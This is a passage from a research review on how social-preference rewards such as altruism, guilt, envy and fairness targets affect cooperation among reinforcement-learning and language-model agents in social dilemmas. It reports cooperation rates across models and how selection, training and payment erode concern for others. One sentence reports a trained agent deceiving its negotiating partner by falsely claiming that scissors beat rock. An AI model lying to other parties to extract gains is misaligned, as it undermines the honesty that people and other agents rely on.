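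Suppose each agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the probability that the other will hunt. If both are selfish, both forage, and each becomes less willing to hunt as it sees the other forage. If one is prosocial, with *w* = 1, it hunts. Its selfish partner sees this, raises its estimate, and starts hunting once the estimate passes 0.75. The prosocial agent then earns 2 instead of 1. This fails if the prosocial agent sees its partner forage so often that its own estimate falls below 0.375 first, because it then stops hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that increasing either agent's concern for the other widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. In their simulations of this game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

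The argument depends on a selfish partner preferring to hunt when the other agent hunts. This doesn't hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns the partner a higher reward whatever the other player does. A caring villager can refrain from logging for a thousand rounds, at a loss each time, and a selfish neighbour will learn only that logging is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in such games.

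Even in games like Stag Hunt, one agent's influence has limits. When five agents each played with a single central agent, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all would hunt. But one prosocial agent made little difference when all five played with each other. In a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

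How much one prosocial agent helped also depended on how the agents explored. In one grid game, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a ripe plant gives 2 points to both players. One prosocial agent helped in this game because agents wandering at random often reach a ripe plant, and a partner who waits makes waiting easy to learn. In a grid version of Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent helped very little. The stag chases the nearest agent, and the other agent rarely happens to reach it at the same moment, so the agent being chased learns to run away before it discovers that hunting together is rewarded.

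### Guilt and envy

An agent may also care about how its reward compares with other people's. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a formula for this from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people in experiments give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. With *n* agents,

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{k_{\text{envy}}}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{k_{\text{guilt}}}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

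The first sum is how far the others are ahead of the agent, and the second is how far it is ahead of them.

In the forest, a villager who logs while the neighbour holds back gets 4 and the neighbour gets 0. Guilt reduces the value of this outcome to the villager to 4 − 4*k*_guilt, which is less than the 3 from also holding back once *k*_guilt exceeds 1/4. If the neighbour logs, guilt gives the villager no reason to hold back, because doing so would leave the villager behind. Guilt this strong therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as the logarithmic objective of Xu and colleagues does. Envy gives the villager a reason to bring down whoever is ahead but never a reason to hold back, so it can help the group only if agents can punish.

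Rewards in a Markov game arrive at different times, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead gave each agent a running total in which older rewards fade,

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t ,$$

where γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how fast they fade. Every agent saw everyone's running total at every step.

Groups of five agents learned to play the pollution-clearing game Cleanup and Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point of reward to fine another agent 50. Selfish agents did badly in both. In Cleanup, when all five agents were guilty, two of them came to do most of the cleaning and the group's harvest was large. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the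 orchard productive, because it fined those who took too much.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents cooperate in each game. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that cleaning is the quickest way to stop being ahead, since it makes apples grow for the others. Fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning itself attractive. In Harvest, an agent cooperates by leaving apples alone, and whether it is ahead depends on the constantly changing positions of the apples. Guilt is therefore a noisy signal, whereas a fine arrives just after the agent has overpicked. Guilt also has no effect while everybody defects, because nobody is ahead. In Cleanup, some agents learn to cooperate early in training, so the others get ahead and feel guilty, but in Harvest agents first learn to grab apples.

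Guilt and envy seem to work in large part because they penalise overpicking almost at once. The damage from overpicking takes a long time to show up in an agent's own harvest, and learning algorithms are bad at tracing a loss back to something that happened hundreds of steps earlier. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward, its benefit disappeared.

Both solutions have drawbacks. In Harvest, the envious agents saved the apples but lost a lot of reward to fines. In Cleanup, the solution only worked when most of the group was guilty, because selfish agents can easily exploit a few guilty ones.

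### A target ratio

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's welfare relative to their own. Psychologists measure it by asking people to divide resources, and it predicts behaviour to some extent. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that it correlates with how much people cooperate in the Centipede Game, a dilemma in which players take turns.

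McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an angle. If an agent's own reward is *r*ᵢ and the others' average reward is *r̄*, the agent's reward angle and its objective are

$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - k\,\lvert \theta^{*}-\theta_i\rvert ,$$

where θ\* is the angle the agent aims for and *k* is the strength of the preference. An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with a target of 45° wants as much as the others have on average, and one with a target of 90° wants the others to have everything. Like the inequity-averse agents, it needs the others' running totals.

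The angle depends only on the ratio between the rewards, so a 45° target is met equally well whether both villagers have 1 unit of wood or both have 3. The target gives an agent a reason not to exploit a cooperator but, unlike a high *w*, no extra reason to leave mutual defection.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of thirty agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations, all the agents had the same target. In others, each agent's target came from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table shows the total reward that groups earned by the end of training in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples.

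| Population | Mean target | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 2 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Cleanup, only populations with targets much higher than 45° produced apples. This fits the point about ratios, because everyone gets the same reward if nobody cleans and nobody eats.

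The highest figure for Cleanup, 1,939, comes from a mixed population, and McKee and colleagues take this as a sign that variety helps. They argue that agents with changing partners learn more flexible behaviour, while in uniform groups some agents specialise in serving the others whatever the rest of the group does. But the comparison includes no uniform population at 75°, so the gain may come from the slightly lower target rather than the mixing. At 45°, where both kinds exist, mixing raised the harvest by about 100, less than half the standard deviation between mixed populations. In uniform populations at 90°, a small part of the population ended up with most of the reward, even though every agent's target was for the others to have all of it.

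### Combining altruism with fairness

These early methods make an agent either want others to do well or dislike inequality. Wei and colleagues combined the two using the formula from the previous section, in which a parameter ρ sets how strongly the agent prefers equal rewards. Like Xu and colleagues, they applied the formula to each agent's total future reward. Each agent must still know everyone's rewards.

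The main test used two agents in a hard version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean fail. Each agent gave its own reward a weight of 0.3 and its partner's a weight of 0.7. The test compared these agents with inequity-averse agents, selfish agents and agents that each received the pair's average reward.

| Agents | Cleanup runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step, Cleanup | Total reward per step, Harvest |
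|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and fair | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity-averse | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Agents with the average reward did almost as much cleaning in total as the altruistic and fair agents, but one agent did all the cleaning while the other ate all the apples, which was less productive than splitting the work. When Wei and colleagues varied the two parts of the formula separately in Cleanup, a higher weight on the partner increased the amount of cleaning. A stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning and the apples more evenly but didn't change the total amount of cleaning much. With an extremely high weight on the partner, equality fell sharply.

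The advantage is less certain in Harvest. That comparison used a single random seed, and even selfish agents shared the apples almost perfectly equally, so there was little unfairness to correct. In groups of five, changing ρ made no significant difference until it reached an extreme value, and even then the harvest declined during training. The combined method learns more slowly than the others, and its agents tend not to punish free-riders. The main comparisons involve only two agents, so it is unclear whether the combined method would beat inequity aversion in the groups of five that Hughes and colleagues studied.

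### When agents are not alike

Inequity aversion and a 45° target both treat a gap in rewards as a sign that an agent is behaving badly. This makes sense if all agents are alike, but Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness over Equality* how it fails when they differ.

They give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first prisoner stays silent and the one with the conviction betrays them, the silent prisoner serves three years and the betrayer serves five. A comparison of sentences makes the betrayer look like the victim. Demir and colleagues therefore measure each agent's running total against the lowest and highest values that the agent itself has had:

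$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}} .$$

On this scale, the betrayer scores 1 and the silent prisoner 0, and two prisoners who both stay silent score 0.67 each.

The researchers also added a hand-chosen multiplier that strengthens the social preference of agents whose actions have larger effects. Each agent now gets the scores of the agents in view instead of seeing everybody's totals, and those agents also pass on the latest scores they have for agents out of sight.

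In one experiment, ten agents played Harvest, with five earning 0.5 for each apple and five earning 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners were so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a 45° target, both types used their beams equally often, but the high earners were hit more. The low earners were aiming at them, since knocking a richer agent out of the game for 25 steps narrows the gap. The corrected versions fixed both problems. They also helped in Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. Corrected inequity-averse agents learned to take only their own coins faster than uncorrected ones did.

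The study changed three things at once and gave the corrected agents an additional multiplier to tune, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The multipliers varied widely. In Coins, *Fairness over Equality* lists 12 for the high earner and 4 for the low earner under inequity aversion, but 6 and 2 with a target angle. Because the new scale uses the range of rewards that an agent has actually experienced, it may not distinguish an agent that others have always kept poor from one that earns little by nature.

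### Caring without seeing others' rewards

All of these methods give an agent information about other agents' rewards. This is easy in a simulation, but cars from competing manufacturers, for example, have no reason to tell each other how well they are meeting their goals. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) has agents estimate each other's rewards instead. Each agent learns from its own experience what is rewarding, such as eating an apple. During training, it also receives a record of what every other agent saw and did. It then estimates the reward it would have received in the other agent's place, and uses this estimate in one of the older formulas in place of the true reward.

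During training, the agents need a record of everything the others see, which few real agents could get. But after training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

The researchers tried three preferences: simple benevolence (a bonus proportional to the others' average running total), social value orientation and inequity aversion. For each, they compared agents that estimated the others' rewards with agents that saw the true rewards. Some of the estimating agents also had a "look-ahead", which added a prediction of how much the agent itself would go on to earn if it were in the other agent's position.

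- **Escape Room.** Five agents can each pull a lever at a cost of 1. If three pull it together, a door opens and everyone waiting there gets 10, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never pull the lever and earn nothing. Benevolent and inequity-averse agents reached 17 using estimates, as they did with true rewards. Agents with a social value orientation did worse with estimates and got about half of this at best.
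- **Cleanup.** With five agents, estimates produced about as many apples as true rewards under every preference. Under inequity aversion they produced more, and the poorest agent earned over twice as much.
- **Commons Harvest.** With seven agents, benevolent agents using estimates harvested twice as much as selfish ones, but those with true rewards harvested more still.

In Cleanup, agents that guessed others' rewards did better than agents that saw the true rewards. An inequity-averse agent that sees true rewards incurs a guilt penalty as soon as it eats an apple, because the agent cleaning the river has earned nothing yet. When this penalty was large, such agents stopped eating altogether. The guessing agents avoid this problem by looking ahead and counting the apples the cleaner will soon eat. The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, so the result is better evidence for looking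 ahead than for hiding rewards.

When each agent could see only a window of 15 by 15 squares, cooperation collapsed among inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards, even though their estimates were as accurate as before. The look-ahead's predictions, based on this small window, made agents react to reward gaps that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents with true rewards ruined their cooperation. Benevolent agents, whose estimates went directly into the size of each learning update and not into the reward, kept cooperating.

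Commons Harvest was harder because the large fines dominated what the agents learned about reward, so they estimated everything else poorly. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards almost stopped harvesting or kept firing at each other, and finished with an average total of −1,935, even though envy had succeeded in Harvest earlier. Mohamed and colleagues used seven agents and a different learning algorithm, so envy's earlier success may depend on such details.

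The most productive groups were often the least equal. In Cleanup, benevolent agents with true rewards collected the most apples (1,530), but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents using estimates and the look-ahead collected about 12 per cent fewer, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

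An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own tastes will misjudge those whose tastes differ. The researchers tested a mild case in which two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the rest. Agents using these estimates still divided rewards more evenly than agents using true rewards, and earned a similar total. The researchers did not solve the harder case, in which others are rewarded for events that the agent has never found rewarding.

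### Dispositions that language models already have

Language models come to these dilemmas with dispositions that don't come from an intrinsic reward of this kind. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 copies of a model in a simulated city with nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50 residents. When a proportion ρ of the places in a neighbourhood are taken, each resident's satisfaction is 2ρ if ρ is at most a half and 1.5 − ρ if it is higher. The best arrangement is 25 residents in each neighbourhood, which gives everyone a satisfaction of 1 and the city a total of 225.

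The dilemma arises because residents find slight crowding more pleasant than slight emptiness. Suppose a resident moves from a neighbourhood of 20 people to one of 30. Their own satisfaction rises from 0.80 to 0.88, but the 19 people they leave behind lose 0.04 each and the 30 they join lose 0.02 each. The mover gains 0.08, while the others lose 1.36 in total. The threshold *c*/*b* is therefore 0.08/1.36, so a resident who gave the others' satisfaction a weight *w* of just 0.06 would stay put.

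Li and colleagues counted an action as altruistic if it raised the city's total without benefiting the resident who took it. They ran the simulation with and without a public message board where residents could post and like messages.

| Model | Share of best total, no board | Share of best total, with board | Altruistic actions, no board | Altruistic actions, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% | 93% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
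| o3-mini | 86% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 94% | 0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 63.6% |

The logged decisions suggest that only a small difference in concern for others separated the two groups. One o1-mini resident moved to gain 0.02 although, by its own figures, the others would lose 1.46. One DeepSeek-R1 resident gave up 0.02 so that the others would gain 1.42. In both cases, a *w* of about 0.014 was enough to make the altruistic choice worthwhile. The o1-mini resident later turned down a move by which it would have lost 0.52 and the others would have gained 0.92. Making that move worthwhile would have required a *w* of about 0.57.

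Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists" and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers". "Egoist" fits o3-mini, since over half of its actions without the board harmed the city while helping the resident or leaving it no worse off, but it doesn't fit Qwen2.5-7B, which took no such actions in that condition. A third of Qwen2.5-7B's actions harmed both the resident and the city, which looks more like miscalculation than selfishness.

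The instructions may also have encouraged altruism. They gave the formula for the city's total, and the main version asked residents to explain their choice with both their own and the collective reward in mind. The three altruistic models behaved much the same without that request, though the instructions still included the formula. Prompts mattered more for o1-mini. When the instructions told residents to think about how others would respond to their moves, its cities reached 94 per cent of the best total even without a message board.

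Later language models differ just as much in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the game once. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, but cooperation also changed between versions from the same developer. It fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

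Cooperating early in a repeated game can be selfish, because it encourages the other player to cooperate in later rounds. That motive is absent in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. With Affonso's payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator in that round gives up 2 points so that the other player gets 3 more, which is worthwhile only for a player who gives the other's points more than 2/3 the weight of its own (*w* > 2/3). Affonso suggests that models that cooperate in the last round value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may just not tend to reason about when the game ends.

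## Whether concern for others lasts under competition, training and payment

An agent's concern for others may not last. People may replace the agent with one that earns more, further training may reward it only for its own score, or someone may start paying for help it used to give for free.

### Carers in a selfish village

Suppose a fraction *q* of villagers care about their neighbours (*w* = 1/2) and always hold back from logging, while the rest are selfish and always log freely. Each villager shares a forest with one random neighbour. With the payoffs from the forest table, a carer gets 3 units of wood with a caring neighbour and none with a selfish one, which averages 3*q*. A selfish villager gets 4 with a caring neighbour and 1 with a selfish one, which averages 1 + 3*q*.

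Selfish villagers therefore earn one unit more than carers at every *q*, which is the cost *c* of holding back. If villagers copy whoever has more wood, or if those with more wood raise more children, the carers disappear.

### When others can see what an agent wants

Concern for others can raise a person's own payoff if other people notice it and change their behaviour. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) models players who see each other's preferences and choose from a continuous range of actions, such as hours of work. Preferences that earn their holders more actual payoff become more common. A preference affects its holder's payoff directly, through the holder's own action, and indirectly, through the actions of others. A slight departure from selfishness causes almost no direct loss, because an action close to the best one earns nearly as much. The indirect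 effect is usually larger.

For example, suppose two business partners choose efforts *x* and *y*, and the one who chooses *x* earns *x* + *xy* − *x*². Two selfish partners each choose an effort of 1 and earn 1. If one of them gives the other's earnings a weight of 0.1, the caring partner's effort rises to 1.07 and the other's to 1.03. Working harder would alone reduce the caring partner's earnings by 0.005, but the other's extra effort adds 0.037. The caring partner earns the most, 1.125, with a weight of 0.6, while the selfish partner earns 1.56. However, each role in the model has its own population, so a carer only has to earn more than others in the same role.

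The same reasoning can favour spite. In Apt and Schäfer's shared-resource game, a player receives the fraction it takes multiplied by the fraction nobody takes. Two selfish players each take a third and earn 0.111. If one of them is openly spiteful, with *w* = −1, it takes half and the other cuts back to a quarter. The spiteful player then earns 0.125 and the other 0.063, which lowers their total. Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game of this kind, selection does not lead to a population of pure payoff-maximisers, but whether concern or spite survives depends on the game.

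Peysakhovich and Lerer found that visible concern for others can help in Stag Hunt. In the forest, though, a selfish villager logs whatever the neighbour does, so villagers who care about others would have to hold back from logging only with each other. They would then earn 3 with each other and 1 with selfish neighbours, which is never less than a selfish villager earns.

This requires villagers to recognise one another's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that if players meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs. In the forest, that means everyone logs. Partial visibility may be enough to change this. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which players observe preferences with some error and selection still does not produce pure payoff-maximisers.

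### When carers mostly meet carers

Concern can also survive when nobody can see who has it, if carers meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose each villager meets their own type with probability σ and a random villager otherwise. A carer then earns 3σ + 3*q*(1 − σ) on average, and a selfish villager earns 1 + 3*q*(1 − σ). The carer earns more whenever σ is above 1/3, which is again *c*/*b*. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold for relatedness, and relatives living near each other is one way such matching can arise.

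In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) found that when matching works this way and preferences are private, the stable preferences are a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. The moral part values an action by what the agent would earn if everybody did the same, and its stable weight, κ, equals σ. In the forest, each villager gets 3 if everyone holds back and 1 if everyone logs. A villager facing a neighbour who holds back values holding back at 3 and logging at 4(1 − κ) + κ, so holding back is better when κ exceeds 1/3.

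This kind of morality and ordinary concern therefore have the same threshold in the forest, but they can differ elsewhere. In a stag hunt, a moral player who expects the other to defect will still hunt stag if κ is above 1/4, whereas a player who cares about the other's reward needs *w* above 1/2. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair it. It also shows that if players may randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The role of matching is therefore more certain than which of the two preferences selection favours.

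### Letting evolution choose the reward

In the previous section's experiments, researchers chose the extra term in each agent's reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved it instead. Each of 50 agents had a small "reward network", which turned the recent rewards of everyone in its group into an intrinsic reward. Groups of five played Cleanup or Harvest. The agents learned from the game's reward and the intrinsic reward combined, but selection depended only on apples collected minus fines. More successful agents passed on their reward networks with small random changes.

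When groups formed at random and each agent had its own reward network, the networks evolved to be selfish. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, which earned about zero reward. In Harvest, they did only moderately better.

The researchers then tried two ways of structuring selection. One ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. This produced high rewards when agents also had reward networks, but did not help without them.

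The other method kept random groups but gave all five members the same reward network and selected networks by the whole group's reward. The rest of each agent was still selected by that agent's own reward. These agents did as well as the sorted ones and those with the hand-designed guilt and envy of Hughes and colleagues. Because the members shared one network, none could gain by having a more selfish network than the others.

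Both solutions depend on conditions that real competitors may lack. Sorting requires an honest measure of how cooperative each agent is, and the shared network requires someone to impose the same motive on the whole group. All the agents also saw each other's rewards perfectly.

### Hundreds of users who copy success

People who choose an AI assistant may apply a similar selection pressure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with three small language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model was asked for "Collective" strategies, in prompts using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and "Selfish" ones, in prompts using words such as "opportunistic". The model described each strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies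 of each kind.

The programs played three games of 20 rounds. Players could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

- **Public goods.** This is the game described earlier, with a multiplier of 2.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 as well. The best outcome has exactly half contributing.
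- **Common resource.** Each player takes a full share of the stock or half a share. If all take half, the stock grows back completely. If all take a full share, it is gone for good.

The researchers first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions, in groups of 4 to 256. Welfare fell as the Selfish share grew. In the public goods game, however, Gemini's strategies did well even when all were Selfish, because many began by cooperating, while Claude's and GPT's collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40 per cent. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in every group of four, but in groups of 64 even an entirely Collective group reached only half the possible welfare.

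The main simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In every generation, they played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if the two had earned the same, and 73 per cent if the other user had earned the maximum possible and the user who might copy had earned the minimum. Users also occasionally switched at random. The table gives average welfare over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs, where 0 per cent is the lowest possible welfare and 100 per cent the highest.

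| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games. GPT with the Selfish instruction made up 65 per cent of users in public goods and 80 per cent in collective risk. Welfare in collective risk was 23 per cent, higher than in the other two games but slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed.

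Part of the difference in public goods comes from the payoffs, since a player loses more by contributing in a larger group. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the *w* needed to justify contributing is 0.33 in a group of four and 0.49 in a group of 64.

Collective strategies may survive in small groups because they earn more there on average. Many programs respond to what others did, and one player's cooperation is much more noticeable among four players than among 64. Willis and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that some small groups happen to be entirely Collective and do very well. If such luck mattered much, playing more games per generation should have hurt Collective users by evening it out, but raising the number from 4 to 16 barely changed the results.

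The strength of selection mattered more. When users responded four times as strongly to differences in earnings, the Collective share in groups of 64 fell to between 3 and 6 per cent. With a quarter of the original strength, the share was between 23 and 36 per cent, but welfare was still no higher than 26 per cent.

A Selfish instruction sometimes led to a good outcome. In groups of four sharing the common resource, only 12 per cent of users had the Collective instruction after the stronger selection, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent. Most users had adopted Gemini's Selfish strategies, which preserve the resource in small groups.

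An earlier experiment with pairs of players was more encouraging. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. In populations of twelve that started with equal numbers of each type, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 13 to 19 per cent of runs, depending on the prompt, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. They did better when a tenth of actions went wrong at random, because the errors made exploitation harder to detect. A player in a pair can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in an anonymous group of 64 this punishes everyone.

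These simulations leave out much that could protect cooperation, including reputation, communication and contracts between users (covered in a later section). They also assume users care only about earnings. The results show which choices imitation favors under these conditions, but they don't predict how people will choose assistants.

### Training on an agent's own score

Training can change a model's behaviour even if nobody replaces the model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to play each other, rewarding each copy only for its own points. They used open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, all the models cooperated some of the time at first, but defected more as training went on.

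The researchers also designed a game that requires conversation. In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, so the player with the winning hand earns 50 and the other earns 5, an average of 27.5. If they give every coin to the player who values it more, the average is 50. Models trained on their own rewards told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins, earning an average of 27.5.

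Training each agent on the sum of both rewards (*w* = 1) solved this problem, but the agents kept giving to partners who gave nothing back, like the carers in the forest. They earned 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, who earned 50.6.

An algorithm called Advantage Alignment makes help depend on how well the agent itself has been doing. Write *A*ₜ for the "advantage" of the agent's action at step *t*, meaning how much better it turned out for the agent than expected, and *B*ₜ for the partner's advantage. Ordinary training uses *A*ₜ alone. Advantage Alignment instead uses

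$$A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k ,$$

where γ discounts older steps and β sets the strength of the new term. Everything that multiplies *B*ₜ acts as a changing weight on the partner's reward. It is positive when the agent has recently done better than expected and negative when it has done worse. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. With a weight of 1 the total is 1, so training encourages the action, but with a weight of −1 the total is −3 and training discourages it. The formula comes from assuming that the partner tends to choose actions that pay it well, so the agent can influence the partner by changing what pays.

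Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B in this way, and it learned to cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents earned 41.6 when playing each other. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, a much smaller gap than the unconditional cooperators faced. A selfish agent trained against a fixed copy of this model learned to cooperate, but one trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

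Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity more than concern, and its agents partly exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. Training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed. The method needs the partner's advantages during training but not afterwards, and the researchers tested it only with two players.

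Most language models never train on such games, but their general training can also affect cooperation. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models at three stages of training: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; the version after supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers; and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played seven games for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

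When models could see forty rounds of history, the fine-tuned and final versions both cooperated less on average than the base models in each of the six two-action games. In a game where players could pay to benefit two others, and the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost, cooperation fell from 54 per cent in base models to 16 per cent after fine-tuning and 12 per cent in the final versions. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after fine-tuning and 11 in the final versions.

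Most of this growing sensitivity to history appeared when models learned from examples, so reinforcement learning (training on rewards) was not its main cause. One model even became more cooperative after a later stage of reinforcement learning for following instructions. Testing models on a single decision could also be misleading. In the public goods game, the final versions contributed 9 percentage points more than the fine-tuned ones when they played once, but about 1 point less when they played repeatedly.

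It is unclear how much concern for others the base models had to begin with. When the benefit in the giving game fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost, the *w* needed to justify a gift in a single round rose from 0.42 to 0.91, but base models still gave 54 per cent of the time. A rate that is near one half and does not depend on the stakes may come more from indifference between the two options than from concern for the other players.

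### When payment changes the motive

Another way to obtain cooperation is to pay for it or fine those who refuse. If an agent receives *p* for cooperating, or avoids a fine of that size, cooperation pays when

$$wb + p > c .$$

This assumes that the payment leaves *w* unchanged. Suppose a villager with *w* = 1/2 receives 0.3 units of wood for holding back, but the payment makes the decision feel like business and *w* falls to 0.2. The left side drops from 1.5 to 0.9, which is below the cost of 1, so the villager starts logging. A payment of 0.5 would have been enough to keep the villager from logging. Economists call this loss of motivation "crowding out".

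Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where staff had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose over the following weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level, where it stayed even after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

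One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting and now thought of lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, that parents had feared some unknown consequence of being late and learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels. In that case, lateness could have doubled even if the parents cared about the staff as much as before.

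Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments and found that crowding out was common. They distinguish a fixed loss of motivation, caused by the mere presence of an incentive, from a loss that grows with the incentive's size. A large enough payment can make up for a fixed loss, as in the forest. But if each extra unit of payment lowers *wb* by more than one unit, paying more makes cooperation less likely.

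According to the review, an incentive might have this effect by revealing that whoever set it is greedy or distrustful, suggesting that self-interest is appropriate in the situation, or making people feel controlled. It can also shape the preferences people learn over time, which could explain why an effect outlasts the incentive.

Incentives can also strengthen people's motives, though Bowles and Polania-Reyes found this less often. In a public goods experiment by Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), people contributed more when the other members of their group faced punishment for free-riding, even if they faced none themselves. The threat to the others made them less likely to be the only one contributing.

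## How sharing reward gives others a reason to help

A villager who is entitled to part of a neighbour's harvest has a reason to protect it, whether or not they care about the neighbour. Agents can give each other a similar reason to help by agreeing, before they play, to hand over part of their rewards. Willis and colleagues call this reward transfer. In its simplest form, reward exchange, everyone gives up the same proportion.

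### How the exchange works

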